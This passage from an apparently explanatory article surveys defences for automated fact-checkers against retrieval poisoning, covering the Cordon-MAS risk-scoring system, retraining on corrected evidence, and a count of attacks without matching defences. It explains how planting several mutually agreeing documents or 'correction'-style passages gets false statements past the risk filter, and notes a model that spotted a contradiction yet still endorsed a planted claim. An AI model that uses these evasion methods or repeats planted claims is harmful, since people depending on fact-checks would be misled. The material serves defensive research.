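With the first prompt, the model sometimes identified a contradiction while reasoning but still endorsed the planted claim. Yu and colleagues argue that a prompt cannot fully prevent this, because the model that writes the answer still receives the planted text.

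Their own system, Cordon-MAS, therefore keeps the documents away from that model. One model turns each document into short factual statements, which removes persuasive language but not falsehoods. A second component gives each statement $c_i$ a risk score:

$$R(c_i) = I(c_i)\,(1 - S(c_i))$$

$I$ measures how much the answer changes without the statement. $S$ is the share of other documents' statements about the same subject that agree with it. The system rejects a statement if its risk is above 0.65. A third component then checks whether enough evidence remains to answer.

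For example, a planted statement with $I = 0.9$ and $S = 0.1$ has a risk of 0.81, so the system rejects it. If the attacker plants more documents that agree with it and raises $S$ to 0.5, the risk falls to 0.45 and the system accepts it. The formula also penalises a true refutation that appears in only one source, which is a serious problem for a fact-checker.

Across five sets of questions, Cordon-MAS lowered attack success from 27.5% to 2.1%. Even without an attack, it declined to answer 40% of questions, though its answers were more often right. Overall, it answered about 49% of questions correctly, compared with about 53% for the undefended system. This trade-off could be acceptable for a fact-checker, because "not enough information" may often be better than a wrong verdict.

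When planted documents supported each other, 70.3% of their statements passed the risk check. Adding a comparison with the model's own knowledge reduced this attack's success rate on SciFact from 46.9% to 26.5%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the system needs evidence from outside the retrieved documents, such as who published them.

Passages written as corrections were also effective. Attacks on SciFact questions using five planted documents, which said that recent studies had overturned an earlier view, succeeded 26% of the time against Cordon-MAS and 62% of the time without a defence.

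### Training on bad evidence

A developer can also train the verifier on examples of poisoned evidence labelled with the correct verdicts. This was the most effective of the three defences that Wan and colleagues tested. After experts corrected some of the detector's mistakes, retraining it on the corrected examples improved its performance on most kinds of polluted comments. The largest gain was a 36.9% rise in one detector's F1 on a dataset of rumours.

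The retraining needed corrected examples equal to about 6% or 7% of the original training data, and collecting them during an attack takes time. It was also unclear when to stop retraining, because no labelled data was left to test the result. The gains might not extend to other kinds of planted text. Qazi and colleagues' results also show the danger of retraining on unchecked evidence.

Training can help with missing evidence too. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* describes models trained on passages with important details removed. Their macro-F1 at judging whether the evidence was sufficient rose by up to 16.83 points. This training could make a verifier more likely to abstain when someone has camouflaged a passage, but it doesn't help against a planted passage that contains everything needed for a verdict.

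### Attacks without a matching defence

The same survey, published in 2025, counted 53 attacks on automated fact-checkers and found defences for only 13 of them.

| What the attacker changes | Attacks | With a defence |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | 38 | 10 |
| The evidence | 13 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

The two attacks on evidence with matching defences add irrelevant search results or remove details from genuine passages. By this count, no attack that plants false evidence had a matching defence designed for fact-checking. The survey did not include general defences for question answering such as RobustRAG, and GLAD and Yang and colleagues' stance quota came later. Neither GLAD nor the quota has been tested against passages written specifically to get past it.
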